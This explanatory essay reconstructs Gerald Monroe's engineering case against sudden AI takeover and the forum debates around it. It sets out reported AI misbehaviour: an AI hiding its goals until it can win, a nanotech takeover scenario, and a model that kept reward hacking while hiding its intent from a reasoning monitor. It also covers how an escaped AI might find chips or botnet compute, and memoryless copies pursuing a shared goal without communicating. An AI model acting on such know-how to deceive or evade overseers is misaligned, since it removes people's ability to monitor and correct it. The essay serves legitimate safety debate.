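# Gerald Monroe's engineering arguments against AI doom

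## What was Gerald Monroe arguing, and against whom?

Gerald Monroe is a commenter who argued, mostly between 2022 and 2024, that artificial intelligence (AI) is unlikely to take over the world suddenly. They argued from engineering that experiments take time, factories take longer to build, and careful builders can arrange software so that it has little chance to plot. Monroe concluded that people should build AI quickly and not pause. They made this case on two internet forums where many regulars believed nearly the opposite.

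One is LessWrong, which the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to discuss how to reason well. It later became one of the main places to argue about whether advanced AI will kill everyone. The other is the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them came to rank AI among the most serious risks to humanity. Readers on both sites vote comments up or down, and a user's karma is the running total of those votes.

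### What survives of the comments

Monroe argued mostly in replies to other people, so the whole case isn't in one place. The clearest source is Monroe's EA Forum profile, which has 65 comments (and a karma total of −69), because there is no doubt about who wrote them. Comments on LessWrong are harder to attribute. An archived copy of the threads marks Monroe's comments as deleted, and many copies leave out commenters' names. Sometimes the only sign of who wrote a comment is a reply that uses Monroe's name.

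The LessWrong and EA Forum accounts almost certainly belong to the same person. They share a name and make the same arguments. One EA Forum comment also continues a dispute with "Max on lesswrong" about how much hardware a human-level AI would need, and the LessWrong Monroe mentioned a user called Max who was very worried about AI. An older LessWrong account, GeraldMonroe, written without a space, posted around 2013 about cryonics, the cost of space launches and Harry Potter fan fiction. It may belong to the same person, but that would be a guess, because nothing on its page connects it to the later account, and when Monroe linked to their own account in 2024, the address had a hyphen in the name.

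That 2024 link comes from *What's with all the bans recently*, a question Monroe posted on LessWrong that April after moderators had restricted how often Monroe and a number of other users could comment. The head of the site replied, named Monroe as the author of the question, and said the staff had already had three conversations with them about the quality of their contributions. Monroe said nobody had shown them a specific offending comment. Monroe at first suspected that the restrictions depended on users' opinions about AI, since they counted the site's owners among the "doomers", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. They dropped that theory after checking the restricted users one by one and finding plenty of doomers among them.

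Still, much of Monroe's audience thought the basics were settled. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, the staff described LessWrong as a well-kept garden with stricter standards than most of the internet, where users need not keep reopening some questions.

### The argument Monroe opposed

Yudkowsky set out the doom argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental tasks a person can, would kill everyone. *AGI Ruin* also appeared on the EA Forum, so Monroe's readers on both sites could be expected to know it. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AGI if it did something hugely useful and had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he claims that nobody is on course to achieve even that.

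He assumes two older ideas are true. Orthogonality is the idea that an agent of practically any intelligence can have practically any goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. As Yudkowsky puts it, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead".

Yudkowsky's argument starts with speed. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and surpassed all human knowledge of the game within about a day. Yudkowsky sees no reason why AI should stall at the human level in other fields, or need as much evidence as people do to reach a conclusion. In theory, each bit of data that the learner could not already predict can eliminate at most half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses, but he thinks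 this limit is very far above what humans achieve. He also thinks AI ability will probably grow in sharp bursts, as human ability did when people went from farming to advanced technology in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

Together, these claims point towards a fast takeoff, or "foom", in which AI goes from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman within days to months. Go is an example that favors this view, because a computer can play millions of games without touching the physical world. Much of Monroe's case starts from the fact that most useful work can't be practiced that way.

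Speed alone would not be deadly if the AI wanted what people want. Developers train a neural network by scoring its outputs and adjusting the network until the score improves. Yudkowsky argues that nothing in this process makes the system adopt the score, or what the developers meant it to measure, as its own goal. His evidence is evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who invented contraception. He admits that this is a single case, but gives it great weight because it is the only time a process of trial and selection has produced a general intelligence.

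He also has a more abstract reason to expect training to make a system skilled without giving it the goals its developers want. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it doesn't correct a goal that agrees with the developers' wishes in every training case, however badly that goal would diverge elsewhere. Having people supply the training scores doesn't fix this, since people make predictable mistakes, and a system that learned their scores perfectly would learn the mistakes too.

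An AI with the wrong goals and a good grasp of its situation would then have a motive to hide those goals. In what is usually called a treacherous turn, the AI behaves well while it is weak, then acts against people once it can win. If this is possible, it undermines testing, because a developer would see good behaviour whether or not the AI's goals were wrong. Yudkowsky adds that an AI could conceal how capable it is, and even whether it has begun to think strategically. A laboratory also can't properly rehearse the turn, because an AI first seriously considers overpowering its makers when it expects to succeed, and any earlier test is a simplified version of the problem.

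Yudkowsky's example of how the AI would win, starting with no body and no army, is nanotechnology, machinery built at the scale of molecules. The AI gets onto the internet and emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture assembles itself into a tiny factory, which builds better machinery, and that machinery builds artificial bacteria that live on sunlight and air. The bacteria spread through the atmosphere and into people's blood, then kill everyone within the same second, set off by a timer.

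Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound, something a sufficiently powerful mind could do if it found nothing better, so a critic who finds flaws in the beaker scenario has not refuted him. But the scenario makes the strong assumption that an AI can get from thinking to overwhelming physical power with almost no help from human industry and without a long run of failed attempts. Any substitute scenario would probably make the same assumption.

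Yudkowsky says "practically all of the real lethality comes from" the first critical try, meaning the first run of an AI able to kill everyone. He expects people would work out how to build safe AGI if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, as they usually do in science. But nobody can correct a mistake made on that first run. Developers can learn from weaker systems, but they still have to hope that the lessons carry over to a system that thinks in new ways and has new options.

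He also thinks that declining to build AGI would not remove the danger, because the chips that run AI are everywhere and the methods keep improving. He expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can. If all the big players held back together, they would only delay the danger, unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. A cautious laboratory that built only weak, safe systems would not stop others from building dangerous ones. He concludes that someone has to use a powerful AI for what he calls a pivotal act, a single step large enough to stop everyone else from building a deadly one. His stand-in example, which he says he does not advocate, is burning all the world's graphics processors. He thinks no AI weak enough to be safe could do anything on that scale.

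### What Monroe conceded

Monroe accepted more of this than their reputation as a sceptic might suggest. In February 2023, answering a question thread about whether LessWrong was wrong about AI, they put the chance that AI would have little impact by 2100 at zero, barring some unrelated catastrophe (the answer had a score of 22 in the archived copy). They compared the AI of 2022 to Trinity, the first test of a nuclear bomb, in July 1945. Presumably they meant that Trinity had settled that such a bomb could work, even though it had not yet changed anything beyond the test site.

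Monroe's figure of zero drew a fair objection. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a probability of zero always stays at zero. Somebody who really held that number could watch AI stagnate for seventy years and never change their mind. But the rest of Monroe's position still stands if the zero is replaced with 1 or 2 percent.

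A more interesting objection was that AI might turn out like MRI scanners or genetically modified crops, which work and are valuable but have not remade the world. The Trinity comparison does not rule out such a modest economic role, because it is about whether AI works, not how much use people will find for it.

Monroe replied with an argument about return on investment, which they set out more fully in an EA Forum comment. There they wrote that the few technologies societies leave unexploited have small, delayed payoffs, large costs and little room for error, and listed genetic engineering, medicine and nuclear power. AI, they argued, pays off immediately. They calculated a return of more than 100 percent a year on an OpenAI model that had cost $68 million to train, based on their estimate of about $1 billion a month in company revenue and an assumed profit margin of 10 percent.

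A billion a month at that margin would be $1.2 billion of profit a year, a return of well over 1,700 percent. A billion a *year* would return about 147 percent, much closer to Monroe's "over 100 percent", so "a month" may be a slip. Either way, Monroe assumed the margin and compared profit with the cost of one training run, leaving out the research that led up to it. The broader argument only requires AI to earn enough that those who use it can afford more of it and grow richer than those who abstain. Scanners and crops never fed back into their own production in that way. The comparison with them fails if AI does, but looks much stronger if AI's profits turn out to be thin.

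Monroe made other concessions. They thought GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was already general, though less so than a person, because it could sometimes get new tasks right. They expected some AIs to escape human control. They also allowed that humanity might be unlucky, and that building AI was a decision people would have to make regardless.

### Monroe's position in short

Monroe gave probably the most compact version of their view in an EA Forum comment. They wrote that past experience with technology suggests that AI will "probably quench", that it is probably a useful tool, and that "we probably can't stop everyone from building it". They seem to have meant by "quench" that runaway growth would stop itself.

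Monroe and Yudkowsky both doubted that competing powers would hold back on AI for long. Yudkowsky took this as one more reason to expect disaster, while Monroe took it as a reason to get ahead of rivals with AI that people could rely on. Monroe dismissed international agreements because he thought each country would claim to comply while cheating.

They wanted to build AI as a restricted tool. It would get a task and the information needed for it from an authorised user, return a result that people could check, and remember nothing afterwards. Yudkowsky argues against such proposals that a tool weak enough to be safe cannot stop somebody else's dangerous AI. Monroe thought it could, given enough hardware and factories. In his view, large numbers of restricted systems would design and build the weapons, and escaped AIs would be outgunned.

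Whether that would work depends on how much advantage extra intelligence gives. Monroe once defined superintelligence as a machine that does at least 10 percent better than the best living human on most tasks, which is far less capable than the mind in Yudkowsky's beaker story. They expected that gains beyond that level would be hard to achieve, require enormous amounts of computing hardware, and give little advantage over an opponent who already controlled most of the world's industry. They summarized this as "superintelligence saturates". They acknowledged that this was an assumption, but complained that the case for doom also rested on an assumption, that AI could be made vastly more efficient in ways that "may not be possible".

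## Would experiments, factories and chips slow a superintelligence down?

To support the claim that superintelligence saturates, Monroe needs to explain what would hold it back. The fullest explanation is a small growth model presented to Donald Hobson, another LessWrong commenter, in February 2024. The archived copy doesn't name the model's author, but it is very probably Monroe, because the author wants to use superintelligence only in short sessions where it can't tell a real task from a simulated one, and Monroe proposes the same thing on their EA Forum profile.

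Hobson had described AI development as a climb through an orange zone, where AI is useful and still manageable, into a red zone, where it is too capable to control. In this picture, people who expect a slow or a fast takeoff disagree only about how long the orange zone lasts. Hobson wanted to know whether it would last long enough to build the robots.

### How the growth model works

The equations have dropped out of the archived text, but the explanations around them survive, so they aren't hard to rebuild. The first gives the AI's intelligence, g, as the quality of its algorithm, A, times the logarithm of its compute, C, meaning the hardware and operations available to it:

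g = A × log C

The second gives the speed at which the algorithm improves. This depends on the AI's current intelligence and on a limit, S, set by how many situations the AI still gets wrong. In the simplest version, with k as a constant:

rate of change of A = k × g × S

An AI learns from its errors, so once it can handle all its tests and simulations, S falls to zero and it stops improving.

People would first fill the collection with every exam and video game they had. Monroe thought an AI would soon exhaust these, and that chasing the last few marks on an exam would mean memorising mistakes in the answer key. After that, new errors have to come from the physical world. Robots can supply them directly, along with recordings to train a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts how the world will respond to an action. Monroe thought a fixed, hand-written simulator wouldn't be good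 enough for long. People who play a simulation game enough find tricks that work only because of bugs, and an AI that practises those tricks gets worse at the real job.

Robot trials also have diminishing returns. A robot trying a new task makes many mistakes early on and learns fast, but the rarer mistakes take longer and longer to appear. Similarly, medical trials can quickly identify treatments that kill patients immediately, but take ten years to identify those that kill after ten years.

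The last piece is the number of robots, which the surviving definitions suggest was ordinary exponential growth:

R(t) = R₀ × e^(t/τ)

R₀ is the starting number of robots and τ is the time constant, the time they take to multiply by about 2.7. Monroe put τ at 2 to 3 years and credited the estimate jointly to Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. One robot could assemble another in hours, but doubling the robots also means doubling the machine tools that cut their parts and the forges, mines, smelters, chip plants and power stations that supply them. Monroe expected whichever of these grew slowest to limit how fast the robots multiplied. They suspected that chipmaking would be the hardest job for robots to learn, harder than surgery, because a body can heal from a small mistake.

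Growing from a million robots to a billion is a thousandfold increase. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so this takes 6.9τ, or about 14 to 21 years if τ is 2 to 3 years. Monroe may have meant slower growth, because both sides talked about doubling times in the exchange that seems to have produced the estimate. Chinese industry, growing at 15 percent a year, doubles in about five years, and the commenter who appears to be Kokotajlo expected AI-run industry to start at roughly twice that speed and accelerate. If 2 to 3 years is a doubling time, a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, or 20 to 30 years.

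In this model, the AI slows down because S runs out, not because of the logarithms. If S stayed constant, the algorithm would keep improving in proportion to how good it already is, which is exponential growth, even if the AI never got another chip. So if developers can find a steady supply of useful errors inside a laboratory, the AI doesn't have to wait for robots.

The logarithms also have the least evidence behind them. For compute, Monroe recalled a result in which GPT-4's score rose with the logarithm of the number of attempts it made, but couldn't find the paper. For robot trials, Monroe wrote that the logarithm "comes from intuition". The first equation also needs a unit for C, because the choice of unit changes the result. If C is the number of chips, going from 10,000 to 100,000 raises log C from 4 to 5 and intelligence by 25 percent, but if C is operations per second, the same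 purchase raises intelligence by only about 5 percent.

### What Hobson objected to

Hobson thought Monroe was "eyeballing and curve fitting", and answered his medical example with another. Suppose a medical robot makes some mistakes that kill immediately and others that damage DNA and cause cancer years later. It learns slowly from the second kind until it gets a gene sequencer that can detect the damage quickly. Monroe's smooth curve doesn't account for new instruments, which a superintelligence would presumably be good at inventing.

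Learned simulators have bugs too. Monroe had planned for this by having the simulator output a confidence estimate with each prediction, so that the AI would learn less from uncertain ones. Hobson replied that adversarial examples, inputs built to fool a neural network, can make an image classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. An AI training hard against a simulator might well find such cases. A simulator also predicts only what its sensors record. If it predicts camera images and a plan begins with putting buckets over the cameras, the predicted images will then show only the insides of the buckets.

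Hobson also doubted that anyone could get useful engineering out of such a system. A much smarter Sora might correctly work out which grade of steel a bridge needed but still produce only a video of the bridge. If the design had a 10 percent chance of collapsing, nine in ten videos would show the bridge standing.

Monroe agreed and narrowed the claim. The simulators were for training robots on short jobs, such as taking a finished part out of a machine and putting it on a table, and would predict a few seconds ahead at most. Monroe wouldn't trust a superintelligence to design a new bridge at all. But they estimated that design is only about 10 percent of a bridge's cost and labour is most of the rest, so robots could still make it far cheaper to replace old bridges.

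I think this concession costs the model a good deal.

 

Hobson replied that ordinary robots could nearly do such jobs already, and that nothing on Monroe's list needed superhuman intelligence. If so, the model describes economic growth with better robots and has little bearing on how fast an AI could improve once it was smarter than people. Monroe answered that people want to use AI to make things, so the robots, chips and revenue may all arrive before any uncontrollable superintelligence does. Hobson thought our civilisation could not manage to stay in the orange zone on purpose when the rewards for leaving it were huge and nobody was sure where it ended.

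They didn't agree on compute either. Monroe said that, given the logarithmic returns, ten times more compute was probably nowhere near enough for a strong superintelligence. Hobson replied that the logarithm came from repeated sampling, a crude way to use compute, so the GPT-4 result couldn't show what a better method would do with the same chips.

### Can better thinking replace experiments?

Thane Ruthenis, in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, disputed the assumption behind S, that some skills come only from practice. Ruthenis argued that practice is useful only because it reveals how an environment works. People who have just learned the rules of tic-tac-toe can see, without playing a game, that the centre is a good opening square. Real environments don't come with a rulebook, as Ruthenis admitted in the comments, but there are other ways to discover the rules. Engineers could in principle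 build a working rocket at the first attempt using what they had learned from small experiments, some unrelated to rockets, but they don't because it would cost far more.

One commenter, possibly Monroe, replied that a superintelligence couldn't play a worn pinball table like an expert from a photograph alone, because the photograph wouldn't show the irregularities in the surface or the hidden flaws in the bumpers. It would need some contact with the table, but not the thousands of games a person would need. It could film the ball crossing the table from several directions and work out most of the rest.

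The commenter thought nanotechnology was similar. The computation needed to simulate electrons exactly grows exponentially with the size of the system, so for anything large it's easier to build the thing and measure it. A superintelligence could measure a library of small structures and use them to predict others, which would eliminate many experiments but not all. The commenter described the dispute as being over whether 500 years of research could be compressed into five weeks or only into 50 years.

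Ruthenis's side answered with the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It largely solved the problem using data that scientists already had but hadn't fully exploited, and the data needed to design nanotechnology might also already exist. But the example helps both sides, because AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring in laboratories. In another thread, someone who is probably Monroe added that protein engineers still have to make and test their designs.

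*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that some waiting is unavoidable. It compares research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. Replacing the horse with a car ten times as fast cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, whereas speeding up the whole trip tenfold would cut it to 18 minutes. But the page argues that a fast thinker can also shorten the remaining wait, by running many cheap and unreliable tests in parallel or by building a device that works whichever of the thinker's ten best guesses is true. For example, it might order one bacterium engineered to make a whole series of drugs instead of ordering the drugs one after another from a laboratory.

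The historical examples on If Anyone Builds It are less convincing than these suggestions. The Human Genome Project finished only two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, although better methods let the researchers map most of the genome in the last two years. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915 and had to wait until 1919 for an eclipse to test it on new data, but the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, so careful physicists had good reason to believe it sooner. They could make that check because astronomers had already measured the orbit very precisely. A researcher who wants to know whether a drug causes cancer after ten years usually has no comparable data to consult.

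Even if experiments hold a superintelligence back, they might not do so for long. The physicist Michael Nielsen had suggested that a superintelligence would excel where people already have very accurate theories. An unsigned EA Forum comment, probably Monroe's because it closely matches their other arguments, asked why a superintelligence would be limited to existing data. With billions of robots, people could have an AI rank possible experiments by how much they would teach for the money, run the best ones, feed the results back in and repeat. The commenter hoped that any cheap way of causing doomsday would take too much energy to be practical, because otherwise this process could find it. If Monroe wrote the comment, then by their own account experiments would be a bottleneck only until the robots were built.

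### What could happen inside a laboratory

The commenter who appears to be Kokotajlo made the more basic objection that foom comes before any of this. On this view, an AI improves itself inside a laboratory with a fixed amount of compute, and the resulting superintelligences then direct the building of factories, which might take several years. Monroe asked why people would trust such a system to direct anything. That is a fair question about building the factories, but it doesn't show that the self-improvement can't happen.

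*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought in September 2026, addresses the first stage. It examines how a shortage of training data could stop AI from rapidly improving AI software, and concludes that a shortage would only slow the improvement. AI research happens on an AI company's own computers, so when an AI does badly at part of it, the company can study the failure and build training material around it without needing robots. An AI that became good enough at research could then design a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. Forethought expects such an algorithm to carry over to physical work, because learning methods transfer much better than trained networks do. For example, AlphaZero's training method works for both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go.

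Forethought does expect delays. Developers now improve their data partly by paying human experts for demonstrations, but this stops helping once the AI is better than the experts. And when an AI invents a new technique, it won't have millions of human-written explanations to learn from, as it did with older techniques. Forethought would be surprised if these problems made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

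Afterwards, 1,000 people in each job could wear cameras and record their screens, producing about 300 years of experience in four months. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion. These are all forecasts, and the last one also depends on companies agreeing to share their data.

The same study contains a better argument for Monroe, based on compute. Some improvements to algorithms help only when developers also train larger models on more data. If a fixed stock of chips would halve the pace of software progress, Forethought thinks this could very plausibly block the explosion. Monroe may therefore be right that chips matter, even if the argument about robots fails.

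Mathematics is the best evidence that AI can find errors to learn from without physical experiments. Software can check a formal proof line by line, and AI systems have now solved some of the most famous open problems in the field. Monroe expected an AI to run out of useful tests once it had taken every exam people could supply, but in mathematics developers can keep setting harder problems. Nobody has an equivalent checker for a cancer drug or a chip factory, so Monroe's model remains much more plausible for those.

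### How quickly could robots copy the factories?

Current trends are close to Monroe's estimate. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the average doubling time of robot production at about three years, though it varies widely by type of robot. Output can't rise much above the trend until new factories open. The tightest constraint on humanoid robots is the supply of precision reducers, gear units that slow a motor down and increase its turning force. That supply limits production to roughly 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times current output, although Epoch AI expects the limit to rise.

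That trend describes factories run by people, which is not quite what Monroe was modelling. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* starts with AI directing human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers. Forethought estimates that the resulting industry could copy itself about once a year using current physical technology. If that rate held, a million robots would become a billion in ten years. Forethought expects the doublings to get faster, eventually taking days or weeks.

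Monroe's slowest link also limits growth less than its build time suggests. Even if a mine takes three years to build, robot numbers can double every year, provided that each three-year round of construction multiplies the number of mines by eight. Somebody has to pay for those mines well before they're useful, which could be hard if interest rates soar. One speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expected that going from a fully capable humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years. So Monroe's range is somewhat slower than Forethought's but similar to other people's. The early stages take years on all of these estimates, which is a real problem for any takeover plan that needs a robot workforce.

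### Where could an escaped AI run?

Monroe also argued that chips would limit where an escaped AI could go. Max, Monroe's opponent in the dispute about hardware, had estimated that a single consumer graphics card could run an AI with human-level reasoning. On the EA Forum, Monroe asked Max to suppose that only superintelligence, which Monroe defined as 10 percent better than the best human, was worth worrying about. Monroe also asked Max to suppose that, in 99.9 percent of possible futures, even the most efficient superintelligence would need 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips then standard in AI data centres. These would cost about $270 million at the roughly $27,000 Nvidia was charging for each. In that case, the rest of the internet would be "a worthless desert of inhospitable computers" for an escaped AI.

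Monroe offered both premises only for the sake of argument, but gave a reason for the second. They said that searching for a more efficient algorithm is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows how to solve the problem quickly in general, and compared it to guessing a cryptographic key. This is a bad comparison, because programmers can improve an algorithm a little at a time, while a guess at a key is worthless unless it is exactly right.

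Someone, presumably Max, replied that escape would be much harder under those assumptions, but rejected them. The reasoning was that a human brain fits into about 1,000 cubic centimetres and runs on around 10 watts, and it would be surprising if a further 10 percent of ability took vastly more space or power. Monroe agreed that hardware might eventually become that efficient, but thought it would take about 30 years if Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips, continued. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts, 700,000 times the estimate for the brain. Closing that gap in 30 years would require efficiency to double roughly every year and a half, so Monroe's figure is reasonable for hardware alone, though better software would shorten the wait.

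In a LessWrong thread about the same estimate, a commenter who is almost certainly Monroe tried to work out how far an AI could be shrunk. If a human-equivalent AI needed the memory of 800 H100s, it would have to shrink 8,000-fold to fit on an RTX 2070, an old gaming card. The commenter thought known methods might give a factor of 100, about as much as steam engines improved before approaching a physical limit. Another commenter replied that we know the limit for a steam engine from physics, but nobody has a theory of the least hardware that general intelligence needs. They added that the first AGI would be built in a rush, leaving later AGIs plenty to improve. Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* makes an argument parallel to the first commenter's, that brains are already close to the limits of efficiency.

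Monroe was much firmer about botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Monroe said that a million home graphics cards could not replace 10,000 H100s, because each card would sit idle waiting for data. An H100 can send about 450 gigabytes a second to other chips in the same server, and a typical link between servers carries about 50. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second carries 0.0125 gigabytes a second, which is 36,000 times less than the link within a server and 4,000 times less than the link between servers.

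This rules out programs that split every calculation across all the chips, but engineers have found other ways to divide the work. In Petals, a system released in 2022, each volunteer's computer holds a few layers of a language model and passes a small intermediate result to the next computer. It ran a model with 176 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, at about one step per second. For training, Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method lets groups of chips work separately for long stretches before combining results, and in a 2023 test with eight groups it cut communication 500-fold. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model on computers scattered around the world. These projects were all far smaller than a million home cards running a leading model, and Petals was slow, but they show that "no it won't work" was too strong.

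The figure of 10,000 chips also looks high for running anything like today's models. Kimi K2, an openly available Chinese model, has a trillion parameters, which take up about a terabyte at one byte each. Thirteen H100 chips can hold that, and sixteen leave some memory free for running the model. A superintelligence might need far more chips than Kimi K2, but the 10,000-chip premise would have to be true of even the most efficient superintelligence possible.

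Finding those chips could still be difficult for an escaped AI. In *lc's shortform*, a running collection of short posts, the LessWrong user lc wrote that running the newer Kimi K3 independently is hard enough to make someone moderately famous online for a few weeks. It's also expensive, and an escaped AI would have to compete for hosting with everyone else who wanted it. Ordinary users can settle for a smaller model such as GLM-5.2, but lc doubted that a rogue AI would have that option. This obstacle is smaller than Monroe's desert, and money can overcome it.

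Another commenter had estimated that a dangerous AGI would need between 100 and 100,000 graphics processors. If it needed more than about 1,000, governments could probably keep track of the data centres, but if it needed only about ten, it could be hidden in almost any room in a developed country. Someone, apparently Monroe, replied that home graphics cards should be sold without the components that let them work together at speed. The commenter doubted that such controls would hold, since smugglers and chip companies had already found ways around American limits on exports to China. The commenter also thought better hardware and software would eventually make the machines too small to monitor.

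Keeping the AI on its original hardware might not be enough. In the thread about the RTX 2070, the other commenter argued that a contained AI could still work out dangerous technologies, which people could then build somewhere else.

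## Would tools without memory, tested in use, be safe enough?

If a contained AI can still design something dangerous that people then build, controlling the hardware isn't enough. Monroe also wanted to control each job the AI did, using methods software engineers already have.

In August 2023 Monroe introduced themselves in Lizka's *Open Thread* (2023), an EA Forum page for newcomers and general discussion, and wrote that "obvious existing techniques in software should allow us to control AI". Another user asked what those techniques were. The reply, presumably Monroe's (the archived copy has lost the name), credited Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, with the idea of cutting a task into the smallest and shortest pieces possible and erasing the AI's memory after each one. According to the reply, this would fix most problems of alignment, which means getting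 AI to do what people intend.

### One job from start to finish

A comment under *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, a LessWrong post about AIs that do their complicated thinking in readable text, gives a fuller version. Monroe almost certainly wrote it, because both this comment and the EA Forum answer liken Drexler's proposal to "stateless microservices". Stateless software carries nothing over from earlier runs except what someone gives it, so its output depends only on its present input.

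One of the commenter's examples was replacing a car's brake module. The robot's AI would receive a written file describing the job and the current input, such as a camera image. It would output an action, such as loosening a bolt, and then receive the same file with a new image. Anything it needed to know that the camera couldn't show would have to be in a record that people can read. The model's weights would stay fixed, so the system would be the same after ten thousand brake jobs as it was on the first, and engineers could replay any failure by feeding in the same file and images.

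Monroe expected developers to build AI this way because no other kind would be reliable enough to sell. A program that accumulates hidden information can fail because of something that happened weeks earlier, which makes the fault very hard to reproduce. Monroe said they had spent years debugging complex systems, and that every reliable online service they knew of used stateless parts. Monroe argued that a humanlike mind whose thoughts and goals kept changing would be impossible to debug, so nobody would reach the point of needing to contain one.

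Monroe predicted that at least 90 percent of the AIs doing useful work at a professional standard would be stateless "open agents", Drexler's term for systems that divide planning, checking and execution among separate AIs. The post's author had put the chance of the first AGIs being open agents, strictly defined, at 5 percent. That forecast covers only the first AGIs, while Monroe's covers the AIs that businesses end up using, but the author plainly didn't think the field was heading toward open agents.

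### What developers built

Abram Demski, a computer scientist, was easier to persuade. He argued with someone who is very probably Monroe in the comments on *Full Transcript*, the text of Yudkowsky's early 2023 interview on the Bankless podcast. Demski came to mostly accept that commercial systems would avoid building up state ("75% buy, not like 95% buy"). He pointed out that one of the first big restrictions on Microsoft's Bing chatbot limited the length of conversations.

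He still had a doubt about personal assistants. People would want them to remember earlier conversations, and products like art generators and entertainment chatbots don't need extreme reliability. He also expected AI to become more of an agent, pursuing aims over many steps, partly by design and partly as a side effect of other improvements.

Monroe replied that an assistant could remember and still be stateless. The company would store the conversation as text and include it in the next session's input, and a different model could continue it. The weights wouldn't change, and the system wouldn't keep a running count of satisfied users to try to increase.

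Demski was right that people would want memory, and Monroe was largely right about how developers would provide it. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, and such features generally work by adding stored text to the model's input.

Long-running agents are harder to reconcile with the forecast. Coding agents such as Claude Code, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2025, write programs, run them and act on the results over many steps. Each call to the model can be stateless in Monroe's sense, but late in a long job the input is mostly code, notes and test results from earlier calls, and a supervisor is unlikely to read all of it closely.

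According to the Translucent Thoughts post, a small, bounded AI doesn't, for example, write 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to decide its next step, launch several programs and then pass the results to a fresh copy of itself. Coding agents now do something much like this. So Monroe's 90 percent may be about right on the narrow definition of "stateless", but that definition turned out to allow systems very unlike the brake robot. Coding is also an easy test of the forecast, since a programmer can usually undo a bad edit. The argument from reliability is much stronger for brakes and surgery.

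### Can people trust the readable record?

The post's author told Monroe that memory wasn't really what they disagreed about, since the AIs in the post were mostly stateless too. The danger was in training several parts of a system together and letting them write long passages of free text. A single pass through the network, which produces one token, probably leaves too little room to reason that "I am being trained, so I should behave well until I'm deployed", but ten thousand tokens leave enough.

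Monroe answered that free text *was* a build-up of state, and blamed such build-ups for most software failures. Monroe thought the language models of 2023 were fairly safe because their only working memory was text that people could read, and that adding hidden memory inside the network would be dangerous. Monroe wanted designers to specify exactly what the record may contain, then test it by giving a half-finished job to a different model. If the second model did worse than expected, the first had probably been using the record to store something else.

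This is a good test for some kinds of cheating, but it would miss a record that contained everything the second model needed plus a hidden message, and it might miss a code that both models had learned. The author was pessimistic for a more general reason, which is that training a network to perform well tends to change what its intermediate steps mean, even when they still look like English. But they didn't think the approach was doomed if developers were willing to pay for it.

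An experiment at OpenAI supports this. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker and colleagues trained a reasoning model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. They penalised it whenever a second model spotted an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model went on cheating but stopped revealing the intention. Its reasoning was still readable but had become a worse guide to what the model was doing.

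Monroe argued in the Bankless thread that an AI wouldn't become usefully good at deception, because training had no automatically scored test for it. Demski replied that models pick up many skills nobody trains them for. OpenAI's result favours Demski, although hiding a cheat on a coding task is very different from plotting against anyone. The result also suggests the remedy that Baker and colleagues recommended, which is to avoid training hard against what the model writes in its reasoning.

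### Would it have a reason to seek power?

Monroe argued that a system seeks power when it tries to increase a running score over time, such as money earned, because power gained now helps raise the score later. The brake robot has no such score. It gives the same output whatever order the jobs arrive in, and the company might replace it with another model before any extra power became useful. Monroe also suggested switching between models with different training histories, to make it harder for them to pursue a common plan.

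Demski tried to show that power could accumulate anyway. Suppose a future ChatGPT performs at a high human level, remembers nothing between sessions and sincerely wants to help. It thinks ChatGPT is good for people, so it tends to advise users to rely on it more. When OpenAI's staff ask about strategy, it recommends more computing power and a better model. The sessions don't need to share information, because every copy has the same inclinations. Demski thought that such a system could in practice take over the world within ten years, and that its makers could then build a vastly more capable successor.

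Monroe said this treated the wrong party as the agent, because the companies and governments using the tools would be the ones getting rich and powerful. Demski didn't think it mattered who was called the agent if events went the same way. Demski seems to be right, at least if people follow the advice. Erasing memory stops one copy from telling the next about its plan, but copies that already share a goal can work toward it without communicating.

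Training might also leave a system with wants that persist when nothing is scoring it. Developers use scores to train the brake robot even if it never receives one in use, and the network could end up preferring whatever tended to earn them. Monroe's argument depends on the score staying outside the system. If training built some of the score's influence into the weights, freezing the weights would preserve it.

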